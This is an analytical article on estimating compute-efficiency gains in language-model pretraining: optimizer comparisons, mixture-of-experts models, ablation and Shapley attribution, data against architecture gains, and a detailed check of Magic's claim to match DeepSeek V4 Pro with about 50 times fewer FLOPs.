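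Larger runs favor Muon but don't measure its compute-efficiency multiplier. In *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and Muon beat AdamW at roughly equal training time. These models were not far below the size at which Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall behind. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested Muon at Nvidia on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. On the smaller model, with equal batch sizes, Muon scored 82.5 on mathematics to AdamW's 79.7, and the two tied on coding. The comparison on the larger model doesn't isolate the optimizer, because Muon had twice AdamW's batch size and a different schedule. Khona, Vavre and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of AdamW's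 steps. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect, and if they are right, Muon could have done better.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens per batch | Muon's multiplier over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 399 million to 1.5 billion | 0.8 to 2.1 million | about 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | at least 0.4 million | 1.3–1.4, falling to 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 0.13 million | about 1.4 throughout |
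| Ferbach and colleagues | 45 million to 2.6 billion | 0.07 million | above 1, but shrinking |

Repeating the largest runs by Wen and colleagues with a full sweep of Muon's learning rate and weight decay would be the most direct way to settle the matter. Raising the efficiency multiplier from 1.1 to 1.4 would lower the loss by roughly 0.02 to 0.03, far more than seed noise. If the sweep found no such improvement, that would rule out weight decay as the explanation. A pair of well-tuned runs at 7 billion parameters would also help, because one fitted law puts Muon slightly behind at that size, while the other trend makes it 1.4 times as efficient. With 20 tokens per parameter, each run would take 5.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 4,000 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilization. This would be a small expense for a large laboratory, even with several tuning runs per arm.

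For now, a reasonable estimate of Muon's compute-efficiency multiplier is 1.1 to 1.4 in dense models of about a billion parameters, and the evidence on tuning favors the upper end. No public study has measured the multiplier at the scale of a frontier model.

### Contests with fixed rules

AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, limits how much entrants can tune. Entrants submit a training algorithm, which is scored on how quickly it brings a set of fixed models to target results on fixed hardware. In one track, each entrant chooses a range of hyperparameters in advance for all the tasks, and every entry gets the same small number of tuning attempts. In the other, a single set of hyperparameters must work on all nine tasks, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Entrants may choose the batch size but can't change the language model's architecture.

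In 2025, Kasimbeg and colleagues analyzed the first AlgoPerf contest. A version of Shampoo won the track with tuning, and a form of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule won the track without it. Shampoo's win is good evidence for matrix-based optimizers, because the contest counts the time their extra arithmetic takes. But AlgoPerf covers many kinds of model, including image models, and its results don't provide a compute multiplier for large language models.

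The NanoGPT speedrun, which introduced Muon with its third record, has looser rules. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The starting model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

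The 31-fold figure measures time, so it is not a compute multiplier. One record gained 30 percent by switching to a newly released attention library, and another came from a software upgrade. Contestants may also change the architecture and optimizer together, so a record doesn't always isolate the optimizer's contribution. The list of records includes only successes, all selected for reaching the same loss on the same dataset.

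The runs are also extremely small. At their rated 16-bit speed, eight H100s can do at most 7 × 10^17 operations in 1.43 minutes, about one four-millionth of Kimi K2's training compute. Semenov and colleagues warn that methods that win short speedruns may not be the best for longer training. Muon came out of the speedrun and works in very large models, but its speedups in the speedrun do not predict its gain at scale.

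### A gain that should grow with compute

By contrast, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models may grow with the training budget. Mixture-of-experts models add parameters with little extra compute per token. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krajewski and colleagues whose scaling laws predict this growth, though the prediction extrapolates from fitted curves and may not hold beyond the budgets tested. The study also found further gains from choosing the size of the experts well.

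While designing Kimi K2, Moonshot found that a model using one in 48 of its experts for each token needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given loss than a model using one in eight. This supports using many experts, but both models were mixture-of-experts models, so the gain over a dense model could be larger.

Comparisons between finished models are much weaker evidence. Based on the model sizes and token counts that Liu and colleagues list, training the dense model Llama 3.2 3B took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the model scored 54.7 on MMLU. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, took half as much compute and scored 58.3, but the experts may not explain this gain. Moonlight, which has a similar architecture to DeepSeek-V2-Lite and trained on the same number of tokens, scored 70.0. Differences in data and training recipe can therefore change scores by far more than the 3.6 points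 between Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The main drawback of mixture-of-experts models is the memory they need. Khona and colleagues note that the experts often hold more than 90 percent of a model's parameters. Their 72-billion-parameter model does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 8 billion, but at two bytes per parameter its weights take up 144 gigabytes instead of 16. During training, AdamW's two running averages would add another 576 gigabytes at four bytes each. Muon keeps only one average for each matrix, so it needs about half that. Developers gain most from a mixture-of-experts model when they have plenty of memory and little compute, and may do better with a dense model if memory is scarce.

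An optimizer's gain also depends on the model's architecture. The 72-billion-parameter model sends each token to six of 512 experts, so in a batch of 25 million tokens an average expert processes about 300,000, while the layers that all tokens share process the full 25 million. As the batch grows, AdamW becomes inefficient in the shared layers first, and Muon works better there. Muon's gain could therefore be larger in such a model than in a small dense one, and multiplying separately measured gains for Muon and for the experts could give the wrong total.

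## Dividing a combined gain among several changes

Kimi K2 combined a version of the Muon optimizer, hundreds of experts per layer and machine-rewritten training text. A developer can measure the compute-efficiency gain from each such change alone, but these gains seldom multiply to the gain from the complete recipe. Two changes may overlap because they correct the same weakness, or one may work only when the other is present. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a combined gain of 7.9× for a set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7×.

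### A worked example

Suppose a baseline needs 120 units of compute to reach some loss. Technique A cuts this to 60 units, technique B cuts it to 80, and the two together cut it to 50.

| Recipe | Compute | Multiplier | Logarithm of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A alone | 60 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| B alone | 80 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| A and B | 50 | 2.4 | 0.875 |

Multiplying the separate gains, 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, gives 3.0, which is higher than the actual combined gain of about 2.4. Adding the savings also gives too high a figure. A alone saves 50 percent of the compute and B alone saves 33 percent, which add up to 83 percent, but together they save 58 percent.

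Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Without any interaction, the logarithm of the combined gain would be 0.693 + 0.405 = 1.099. The actual value is 0.223 lower, which is an interaction of −0.223. This corresponds to a factor of 0.8, so the pair delivers 80 percent of the product of the two separate gains.

The interaction comes from A and B together, so the credit for each technique depends on which one is assigned the interaction. If the developer adds A first, A is credited with a factor of 2.0 and B with 60/50 = 1.2. If the developer adds B first, B is credited with 1.5 and A with 80/50 = 1.6. The two factors multiply to 2.4 in either order, but only because every figure refers to the same loss. If the developer measured A at one loss and B at another, the compute of the intermediate recipe would no longer cancel in the product.

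### Ablation designs and their cost

Adding each change alone to the baseline measures its effect for someone who still uses the baseline. Removing each change from the complete recipe, known as leave-one-out ablation, measures what the developer would lose by dropping it. In the example, removal gives gains of 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and their product, 1.92, is less than the combined gain.

Removing one change at a time can badly understate the value of changes that duplicate each other. If either of two changes alone gives a multiplier of 1.5 and the pair also gives 1.5, removing one leaves the multiplier at 1.5. A developer who concluded that neither mattered and dropped both would lose the whole gain. *ModelLens* (2026), a paper on choosing a model for a task, reports that a model's name and its description each helped the prediction a good deal alone but added little to each other,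 and that leave-one-out ablation hid this overlap.

Many papers instead add changes in a single order and report the gain from each step. Chen and colleagues did this, reporting multipliers of 1.08 for a deeper shape, 1.24 for the boundary operator and 1.16 for growth. They also tested the operator without the deeper shape. At 10^20 FLOPs, the shape alone gave 1.08, the operator alone 1.25 and both together 1.34, which is almost exactly the product, so the order of those two changes hardly matters.

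A full factorial design trains every combination, which reveals all the interactions. It also uses the runs efficiently. With three changes there are eight recipes, and the average effect of each change is the difference between the mean of four runs and the mean of the other four. Its random error is half that of a comparison between two single runs. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 16 runs. The trouble is that the number of combinations doubles with every change:

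| Design | Recipes for k changes | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone | k + 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Remove each change alone | k + 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Add the changes in one order | k + 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Add every single change and every pair | k(k + 1)/2 + 2 | 57 | 212 |
| Full factorial | 2^k | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Ten random orders | at most 10(k − 1) + 2 | 92 | 192 |

These counts include the baseline and the complete recipe. To learn how each recipe's gain scales, the developer also has to train it at several model sizes. Each recipe needs its own tuning too, and tuning 1,024 recipes as thoroughly as Chen and colleagues tuned theirs would take about 147,000 small runs.

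Too little hyperparameter tuning can create spurious interactions between changes, because settings chosen for the baseline may suit some combinations better than others. The risk is greatest in small models, which are the only ones that take little enough compute for a large factorial experiment. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried randomly chosen hyperparameters on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. With 16 choices per size they couldn't reliably fit a scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

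When there are too many factors for a factorial experiment, a developer can vary them all at once and fit a formula to the results. Marin, an open project for training language models, used this method to decide how often to sample from each of 200 groups of text, sorted by topic and quality. The team ran just over 1,000 small experiments with different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the sampling weights (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination, but the regression can only capture the kinds of interaction that its form allows.

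### Shapley shares

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the value that a group of players creates together. For a change i among k changes, the share in logarithms is

φ_i = Σ [s!(k − s − 1)!/k!] × [ln M(S and i) − ln M(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other changes, and s is the number of changes in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. With three changes, a change's effect on the baseline has a weight of 1/3, as does its effect on a recipe that already has the other two. Its effect on each of the two recipes with only one other change has a weight of 1/6. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes the result as leave-one-out averaged over all possible subsets.

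With two changes, each order has a weight of one half. A's share is (0.693 + 0.470)/2 = 0.582, a multiplier of 1.79, and B's is (0.405 + 0.182)/2 = 0.294, a multiplier of 1.34. The product of the two multipliers is 2.4, the combined gain.

*Concorde* (2025), a paper on predicting processor speed, uses the same rule. In one of its examples, a program slows down badly only when two components, the cache and the load queue, are both small. If an engineer shrinks them one after the other, the second change accounts for most of the slowdown. Averaging over both orders divides the slowdown between the two components.

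An exact calculation needs all 2^k recipes. A developer can estimate the shares from a few random orders, but this adds sampling error to the noise in the runs.

### What a share means

The multipliers for B are both causal effects, 1.5 when B is added to the baseline and 1.2 when it is added to a recipe that already includes A. The Shapley share of 1.34 is an average of the two, and no experiment in the example would produce it. A developer deciding whether to keep B in the complete recipe should use 1.2. Shapley shares are useful for dividing a total gain without favoring any order of adding the changes.

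Several choices behind the shares are conventions. If the calculation uses units of compute saved instead of logarithms, A gets 45 of the 70 units, or 64 percent instead of 66 percent. How the changes are divided into entries can matter much more. Suppose two techniques give a multiplier of 2 whether used alone or together. Each gets a share of 1.41. If someone lists one of them as two parts, either of which gives the full multiplier of 2, all three entries get 1.26, and the combined share of the two parts is 1.59, up from 1.41 without any new experiment.

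Shares also change with the test and the stage of training. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divided arithmetic exercises with two to five operators into eight groups and measured all 256 combinations of the groups. The group whose exercises matched the test became the largest contributor later in training, and some interactions between pairs of groups changed sign during training.

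The shares also don't describe how researchers came up with the techniques. If nobody would have thought of B without A, A arguably deserves part of the historical credit for B, even if the two don't interact in training.

### Data against model recipes

Patel and Han applied a factorial design to the history of pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover optimizers, normalization, position encodings and initial settings. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection.

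They trained combinations at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. For each combination, they varied the model size to find the compute-optimal size. They tuned the peak learning rate at five pairings of model size and data and fitted a formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published suitable values. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on any one text would have favored some of the datasets.

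Each multiplier is the older version's compute budget divided by the smallest budget at which the newer version matched its score. At 10^19 FLOPs, the multiplier was 12.0 for the change from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one and 3.7 for the change in model recipe. The yearly multipliers were 1.51 for data and 1.24 for models.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and dataset once each at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. A regression that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 percent contains both interaction and noise. They conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent.

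The two changes appear to overlap more than that when measured together. Going from the 2019 recipe and dataset to the 2025 versions of both gave a 1.57-fold gain per year. Over six years this compounds to about 15-fold, or 11 to 20 within one standard error, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

A regression can miss an interaction of this size and still explain most of the variance, because most of the variance comes from the large differences between old and new. In the example with A and B, additive effects explain 97 percent of the variance in the four logarithms, although multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by a quarter. If the four multipliers are 1, 3.7, 12.0 and 15, additive effects explain 94 percent, although multiplying overstates the joint gain threefold.

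The overlap affects how much credit data should get. Suppose both separate figures describe changes to the 2019 baseline. Counting data first gives data a factor of 12.0 and leaves 1.25 for models. Counting models first gives models 3.7 and data 4.0, nearly a tie. The Shapley shares are about 7.0 for data and 2.1 for models. Data gets more credit in each case, but the headline ratio of 3.24 to 1 depends on measuring data and models separately.

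The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text does little for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect different datasets to do well on a coding test. Some curators now train a classifier to predict which text improves a model's performance, so part of the factor of 12.0 could come from selecting text that suits this kind of test. One reader commented on the post that the comparison should have used perplexity, but that would have required a test text that favored none of the seven datasets.

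Other work gives some support for the ranking. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made the same argument a year earlier, though it added that new architectures and optimizers such as Muon were starting to contribute more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that one category of training-efficiency improvements, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, has probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. That limit works out to about 30 percent a year, close to the 24 percent that Patel and Han measured for models. The estimate excludes data, techniques for longer passages, and optimizations for a particular hardware setup or model size, which the post treats separately.

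Evidence on the size of the data gain is more mixed. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in a study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that the latest datasets could have a larger effect.

### Whether the data gain holds for larger models

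Patel and Han warn that their result may not carry over to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one may learn something useful from almost any text.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this idea directly. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, using whatever number of passes gave the best results. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Even documents with their words in random order helped a model of that size after enough training.

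The test texts were curated or synthetic, which makes the better result for unfiltered text more convincing. But the filtered versions did worse partly because they were so small. The strictest filter kept only 2.1 percent of the sample, so the model trained repeatedly on the same 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to an archive of 240 trillion. They predict that training on the whole archive could beat training on one standard filtered version from about 10^30 FLOPs. That is more than 300,000 times Kimi K2's training compute, so the caution is right in principle but doesn't yet apply to moderate filtering.

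Strict filtering could reach its limits much sooner. One heavily filtered version of the archive contains 3.8 trillion tokens, and a run as long as Kimi K2's would have to go through it four times. According to earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite, the returns from repetition start to diminish at about four passes.

Modern datasets would give a far larger gain over OpenWebText in a large run than in a small one, because of their size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, so none of the datasets ran out, and the factor of 12.0 mostly reflects the quality of the text. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 1,700 passes through OpenWebText.

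The model side has a similar problem, because Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 probably misses some of what newer architectures contribute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that several differences between architectures barely show when a model with 1.3 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and such a run uses about 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. Patel and Han also expect the true uncertainty on the model side to be larger than their error bars, since they did only limited tuning.

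### Techniques that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han also caution that much work on model recipes let developers use more compute and was never meant to reduce the compute that small runs need. They link to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which goes through the main examples.

Query-key normalization hardly changes the loss of a small model but is vital for stable training of a large one. To decide how much attention to pay to an earlier token, a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and adds up the products to get a score. It then takes exponentials to turn the scores into weights. If the numbers in these lists grow during training until every score doubles, the ratio between any two weights is squared, so a ratio of 150 becomes 22,500. Eventually the numbers can exceed what a low-precision format can hold, and the loss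 spikes. Larger models are more at risk because each score is a sum of more products. Normalization limits the scores by keeping the queries and keys at a fixed magnitude.

Residual connections solve an older problem, which is that each layer in a simple stack multiplies the signal it receives. Over 100 layers, a signal that grows by a tenth at each layer becomes almost 14,000 times larger, and one that shrinks by a tenth at each layer nearly vanishes. Residual connections instead add each layer's output to a running total, which made deep models trainable.

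Optimizers can also have this role. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that simple gradient descent with momentum was never good enough for large-scale training, which became possible only with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with simple gradient descent at batch sizes above 128. Large batches let a developer spread a run over many chips, so an optimizer that works with them is valuable even if it saves no operations.

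The compute multiplier cannot measure the benefit of a technique that prevents large training runs from failing. At small scale, the recipes with and without the technique both train normally, and the multiplier is close to one. At large scale, the run without it breaks down before reaching the target loss, so the multiplier is undefined. Shapley shares don't solve this, because they require a value for every combination of changes, including those that fail. The practical solution is to include the technique in both recipes and measure the gain from the other changes.

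Some enabling techniques don't add to the multiplier for a simpler reason: they don't lower training FLOPs by much. One example is grouped-query attention, which lets several queries share one set of stored keys and values. This reduces memory traffic when the finished model writes text, and it made much longer passages practical. Patel and Han note that it doesn't show up as a gain in their study.

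The line between changes that enable scaling and changes that improve efficiency is not sharp. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* suggests that most bottlenecks start as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale. If so, the gain from fixing one should grow with scale across a ladder of small runs. In experiments with models of up to 268 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues found that pre-normalization, which rescales the signal before each layer's computation instead of after it, worked better as the models grew. But a numerical overflow may not show up in the loss until it happens.

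A better measure for an enabling technique is the largest run that each recipe can complete. Suppose normalization raises this limit from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOPs and has a multiplier of one. A developer with enough chips for the larger run can use a thousand times as much compute, while one limited to 10^21 FLOPs gains nothing. Finding the limit directly requires paying for large runs that fail, so experimenters should at least report how many runs became unstable with each recipe, at what size and at which learning rates.

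## Checking a published efficiency claim

A laboratory can rerun its own baseline, but a reader of its announcement has to use a headline multiplier, a chart and perhaps some footnotes to work out what was compared. The checks below start with the baseline and the compute count, because even a good test set can't correct for errors in either.

1. Identify the baseline. Find out who trained it, when, and whether its developer was trying to keep training compute low.
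2. Recompute the FLOPs on both sides from the parameters and tokens, and note what the count leaves out.
3. Look at the text or tasks that the developer used to judge the two models equal, and at who wrote them.
4. Establish whether the developer trained a model that reached the baseline's performance or read the figure off a fitted curve.
5. Compare the range of compute behind the curve with the scale at which the developer states the gain.
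6. List what is missing, such as model size, token count and the gain from each change.
7. Work out who else could repeat the comparison, and what they would need.

Magic announced on September 8, 2026 that its pretraining recipe had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. The company published enough detail to apply these checks to much of the claim.

### The baseline and the count

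V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters, and 33 trillion training tokens. Magic downloaded each open model, read the size of every parameter block from the files, and added up the active parameters instead of relying on such round figures. It left out the token embeddings and the extra heads that some models use in training to predict several tokens at once.

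| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 9.67 × 10^24 | 675 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 6.60 × 10^24 | 364 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.95 × 10^24 | 489 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2.55 × 10^24 | 2,411 |
| Magic's largest current run | not given | not given | 1.63 × 10^24 | unknown |
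| Magic's next largest | not given | not given | 1.58 × 10^23 | unknown |

The 6ND products for the open models are correct, and anyone can recompute them. Leaving out V4 Pro's extra prediction head makes its count slightly too low, which works against Magic's claim. Readers have to take the counts for Magic's own models on trust. 6ND assumes that each active parameter takes part in one multiplication per token, so it would miss half the work of a design that sends every token through the same layers twice. Magic attributes its progress to changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but doesn't say whether any of them adds operations that the formula misses.

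Some of the 50-fold gap also arises because DeepSeek had aims besides reaching a low loss with little compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company built a larger multilingual corpus than for V3 and gradually lengthened the training passages from 4,000 tokens to a million. It used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which let many chips share the work but may reduce how much the model learns from each token. Magic's main tests cover code, research papers and mathematics, so V4 Pro gets little or no credit for handling other languages or very long documents.

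### What overtraining adds

V4 Pro was trained on 675 tokens per active parameter, far above the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. A comparison of training FLOPs includes the extra compute used for this overtraining but not the compute saved when the finished model runs.

The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much more compute V4 Pro used than a compute-optimal model with the same loss. With the constants from the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, V4 Pro's penalty for limited size is 482/N^0.348 = 0.092 and its penalty for limited data is 2,085/D^0.366 = 0.024, for a reducible loss of 0.116. In a compute-optimal model, the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty is 0.366 to 0.348, so the same loss splits into 0.059 for size and 0.057 for data. These penalties correspond to 173 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. Training such a model would take 3.2 × 10^24 FLOPs,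 about a third of what DeepSeek used.

| Constants | Best size | Best token count | FLOPs | V4 Pro's compute relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, exponents as printed (0.34 and 0.28) | 104 billion | 12.4 trillion | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| Original fit, less rounded (0.339 and 0.285) | 124 billion | 8.9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 |
| Replicated fit | 173 billion | 3.0 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 |

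The replicated fit is the better guide, and dividing by its 3.1 turns a 50-fold advantage into a 16-fold one.

That correction is probably too large. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to dense models, which use every parameter for every token, but V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 33 times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token. The idle experts still store what the model has learned. V4 Pro was trained on only 21 tokens per parameter if all 1.6 trillion parameters are counted. If every parameter lowered the loss as much as it would in a dense model, and the ratio of total to active parameters stayed fixed, the replicated fit would make V4 Pro compute-optimal to within about 1 percent, so no correction would be needed. The right correction should be between a factor of 1 and a factor of 3. The law is also being extrapolated, since V4 Pro took 16 times as much compute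 to train as Chinchilla.

The correction also depends on Magic's ratio of tokens to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOPs trains a model with 36 billion active parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens. At V4 Pro's ratio, the same compute trains a model with 6 billion active parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. In the second case, both sides of the comparison are overtrained to a similar degree, and the raw multiplier is about right. Without the parameter and token counts for Magic's models, a reader can't tell which case applies.

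Whether to correct the raw figure depends on what is being compared. It is a fair comparison of the two training budgets, since DeepSeek did use 9.67 × 10^24 FLOPs. But it overstates how much better Magic's methods are, because it includes the extra compute DeepSeek chose to use to get a smaller model.

### The held-out texts

Magic measured loss in bits per byte on code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. The code came from Magic's own codebase and from private codebases it acquired from other start-ups. The research papers were recent and had few citations. For the mathematical reasoning, Magic had Moonshot's model Kimi K3 solve private problems step by step, and kept the solutions with correct answers.

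To remove overlap with its training data, Magic dropped copies of open-source code that programmers had pasted into the private codebases. It then standardized the text and dropped every test document that shared a run of 96 characters with the training data. It also dropped every test document whose Jaccard similarity to a training document was too high. Jaccard similarity is the number of different short strings that two documents share, divided by the number of different short strings in the two combined. Magic calls its threshold "sensitive" but gives no number.

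Magic could filter the tests only for overlap with its own training data. If V4 Pro trained on some of the test documents, its loss is too low and the multiplier comes out too small, so this error would also understate Magic's gain. But the filter would not catch the habits of Magic's own programmers, or of the start-ups that sold their code, if other code by them is in the training data.

Magic took the unusual precaution of converting the test PDFs to text with a different program from the one it uses for training data. These programs leave traces, such as odd line breaks and misread symbols, that a model can learn to predict.

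### How far the multiplier moves

| Test | V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2 | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 | 31 | 29 |
| Research papers | 45 | 35 | 41 | 24 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127 | 15 | 58 | 72 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 69 | 108 | 62 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 38 | 49 | 26 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 24 | 29 | 16 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 22 | 16 | 12 |

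The headline multiplier of 50 fits private code and research papers as a whole. Within research papers, the multiplier against V4 Pro ranges from 21 in mathematics to 120 in computer science. A high figure for computer science is expected, because Magic wants the best model for coding and AI research and deliberately gives less weight to local news, sports and facts about notable people. The figure therefore reflects the choice of training text as well as a better way of learning from it.

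Mathematical reasoning is the least reliable of the three main tests. Magic's lead there is 127-fold over V4 Pro but only 15-fold over Nemotron 3 Ultra, although the two baselines are almost level on code. Kimi K3 wrote the test solutions, so a model gets a low loss by predicting how a recent reasoning model phrases its work. A base model that saw a lot of machine-written reasoning in pretraining therefore has an advantage, even if it is no better at mathematics. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced machine text out of its web data, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, and released V4 Pro before Kimi K3 came out. Both may have hurt V4 Pro on this test. This doesn't prove that the 127-fold figure is inflated, but Magic's lead over V4 Pro is only 21-fold on papers that mathematicians wrote.

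All 28 multipliers are above 10, so they support the title of Magic's post, which claims a gain of more than tenfold, much better than they support the figure of 50. The full overtraining correction would weaken even the tenfold claim. Under the replicated fit, it would divide the multipliers by 2.2 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2.5 for Kimi K2, 3.1 for V4 Pro and 6.7 for V4 Flash. About ten of the 28 would then fall below 10, six of them in comparisons with V4 Flash, but all would stay above 1. On research papers as a whole, the multipliers against the three larger baselines would be almost equal, at 15 to 16.

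Magic also tested knowledge in 167 narrower domains, using documents that another company's model had reworded so that memorized sentences would not help. It wrote these tests after the current training run had begun and uses them only once per model generation. Despite the rewording, Nemotron still predicted specific numbers and phrases from medical sources very well because it had memorized them. Magic does not say that it limits the code, paper and reasoning tests behind the headline claim to a single use.

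### Fitted or measured, and over what range

Magic derived its multipliers from a curve fitted to four trained models, ranging from about 10^21 to 1.63 × 10^24 FLOPs. The curve reaches V4 Pro's loss at 2.0 × 10^23 FLOPs on private code, which gives the multiplier of 48, and at 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs on reasoning, which gives 127. Both points lie between runs that Magic completed, so the multipliers are interpolated, which makes them much stronger evidence than a projection from small models.

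Comparing two models directly gives a rough check. On private code, the run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOPs and V4 Pro both scored 0.202 bits per byte, which makes the multiplier 61. Rounding explains the difference from 48. Between Magic's two largest runs, ten times the compute lowered the loss on code by only 4 percent, so a rounding error of 0.0005 bits per byte corresponds to about 15 percent of the compute, and both scores are rounded.

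For the same reason, an error in measuring the baseline could greatly change the result. At that slope, overstating V4 Pro's loss by 1 percent would raise the multiplier by almost 80 percent. Magic ran the open models in two public programs on two types of chip, found problems with some of the setups, and had Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, check the baselines' scores in its own software. An outside check is useful here because a bug in running a competitor's model makes a company's own recipe look better, so its staff have little reason to look for one.

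Each baseline is a single point rather than a curve, so the multiplier of 48 applies only at V4 Pro's loss. Magic also estimates that matching its largest model with V4 Pro's recipe would cost more than $100 million. It puts the cost of its own final training run at about $4 million, and 48 times that is about $190 million. Applying the same multiplier to that model assumes that DeepSeek's curve runs parallel to Magic's at a scale where DeepSeek has published no model. V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro share most of their training setup, so they allow a rough check of this assumption. Magic's multiplier on code is 29 against Flash and 48 against Pro. Parallel curves would give the same multiplier at both points, so the increase suggests that the gap widens with scale and that the true cost would be even higher. But this evidence is weak, because there are only two models and they differ in their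 ratio of tokens to parameters and in the share of experts each token uses.

Magic also tested the capability of its two largest models on 400 private competition mathematics problems, after giving each a short round of reinforcement learning. The larger model, which used a sixth of V4 Pro's pretraining compute, got 72 percent right, compared with 65 percent for V4 Pro, a gap of about two standard errors. The smaller model, which matches V4 Pro's loss on code with a sixty-first of the compute, got 31 percent. Taken literally, these results put the multiplier on competition mathematics between 6 and 61. Differences in post-training could favor either side, since DeepSeek presumably did far more of it but had many other tasks to cover. Magic could remove this ambiguity by giving V4 Pro's public base model the same short round of training.

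### Testing each change on three models

The total comes from tens of changes. Magic tests a change on three models that span a factor of 100 in compute, fits a power law to the results, and keeps the change if the fit suggests it will help at full scale. Every few weeks it trains a model with a tenth of the full budget, and every few months it trains a full-sized one. Magic adopted this routine partly because many changes that help tiny models, such as those in the NanoGPT speedruns, did nothing for large ones.

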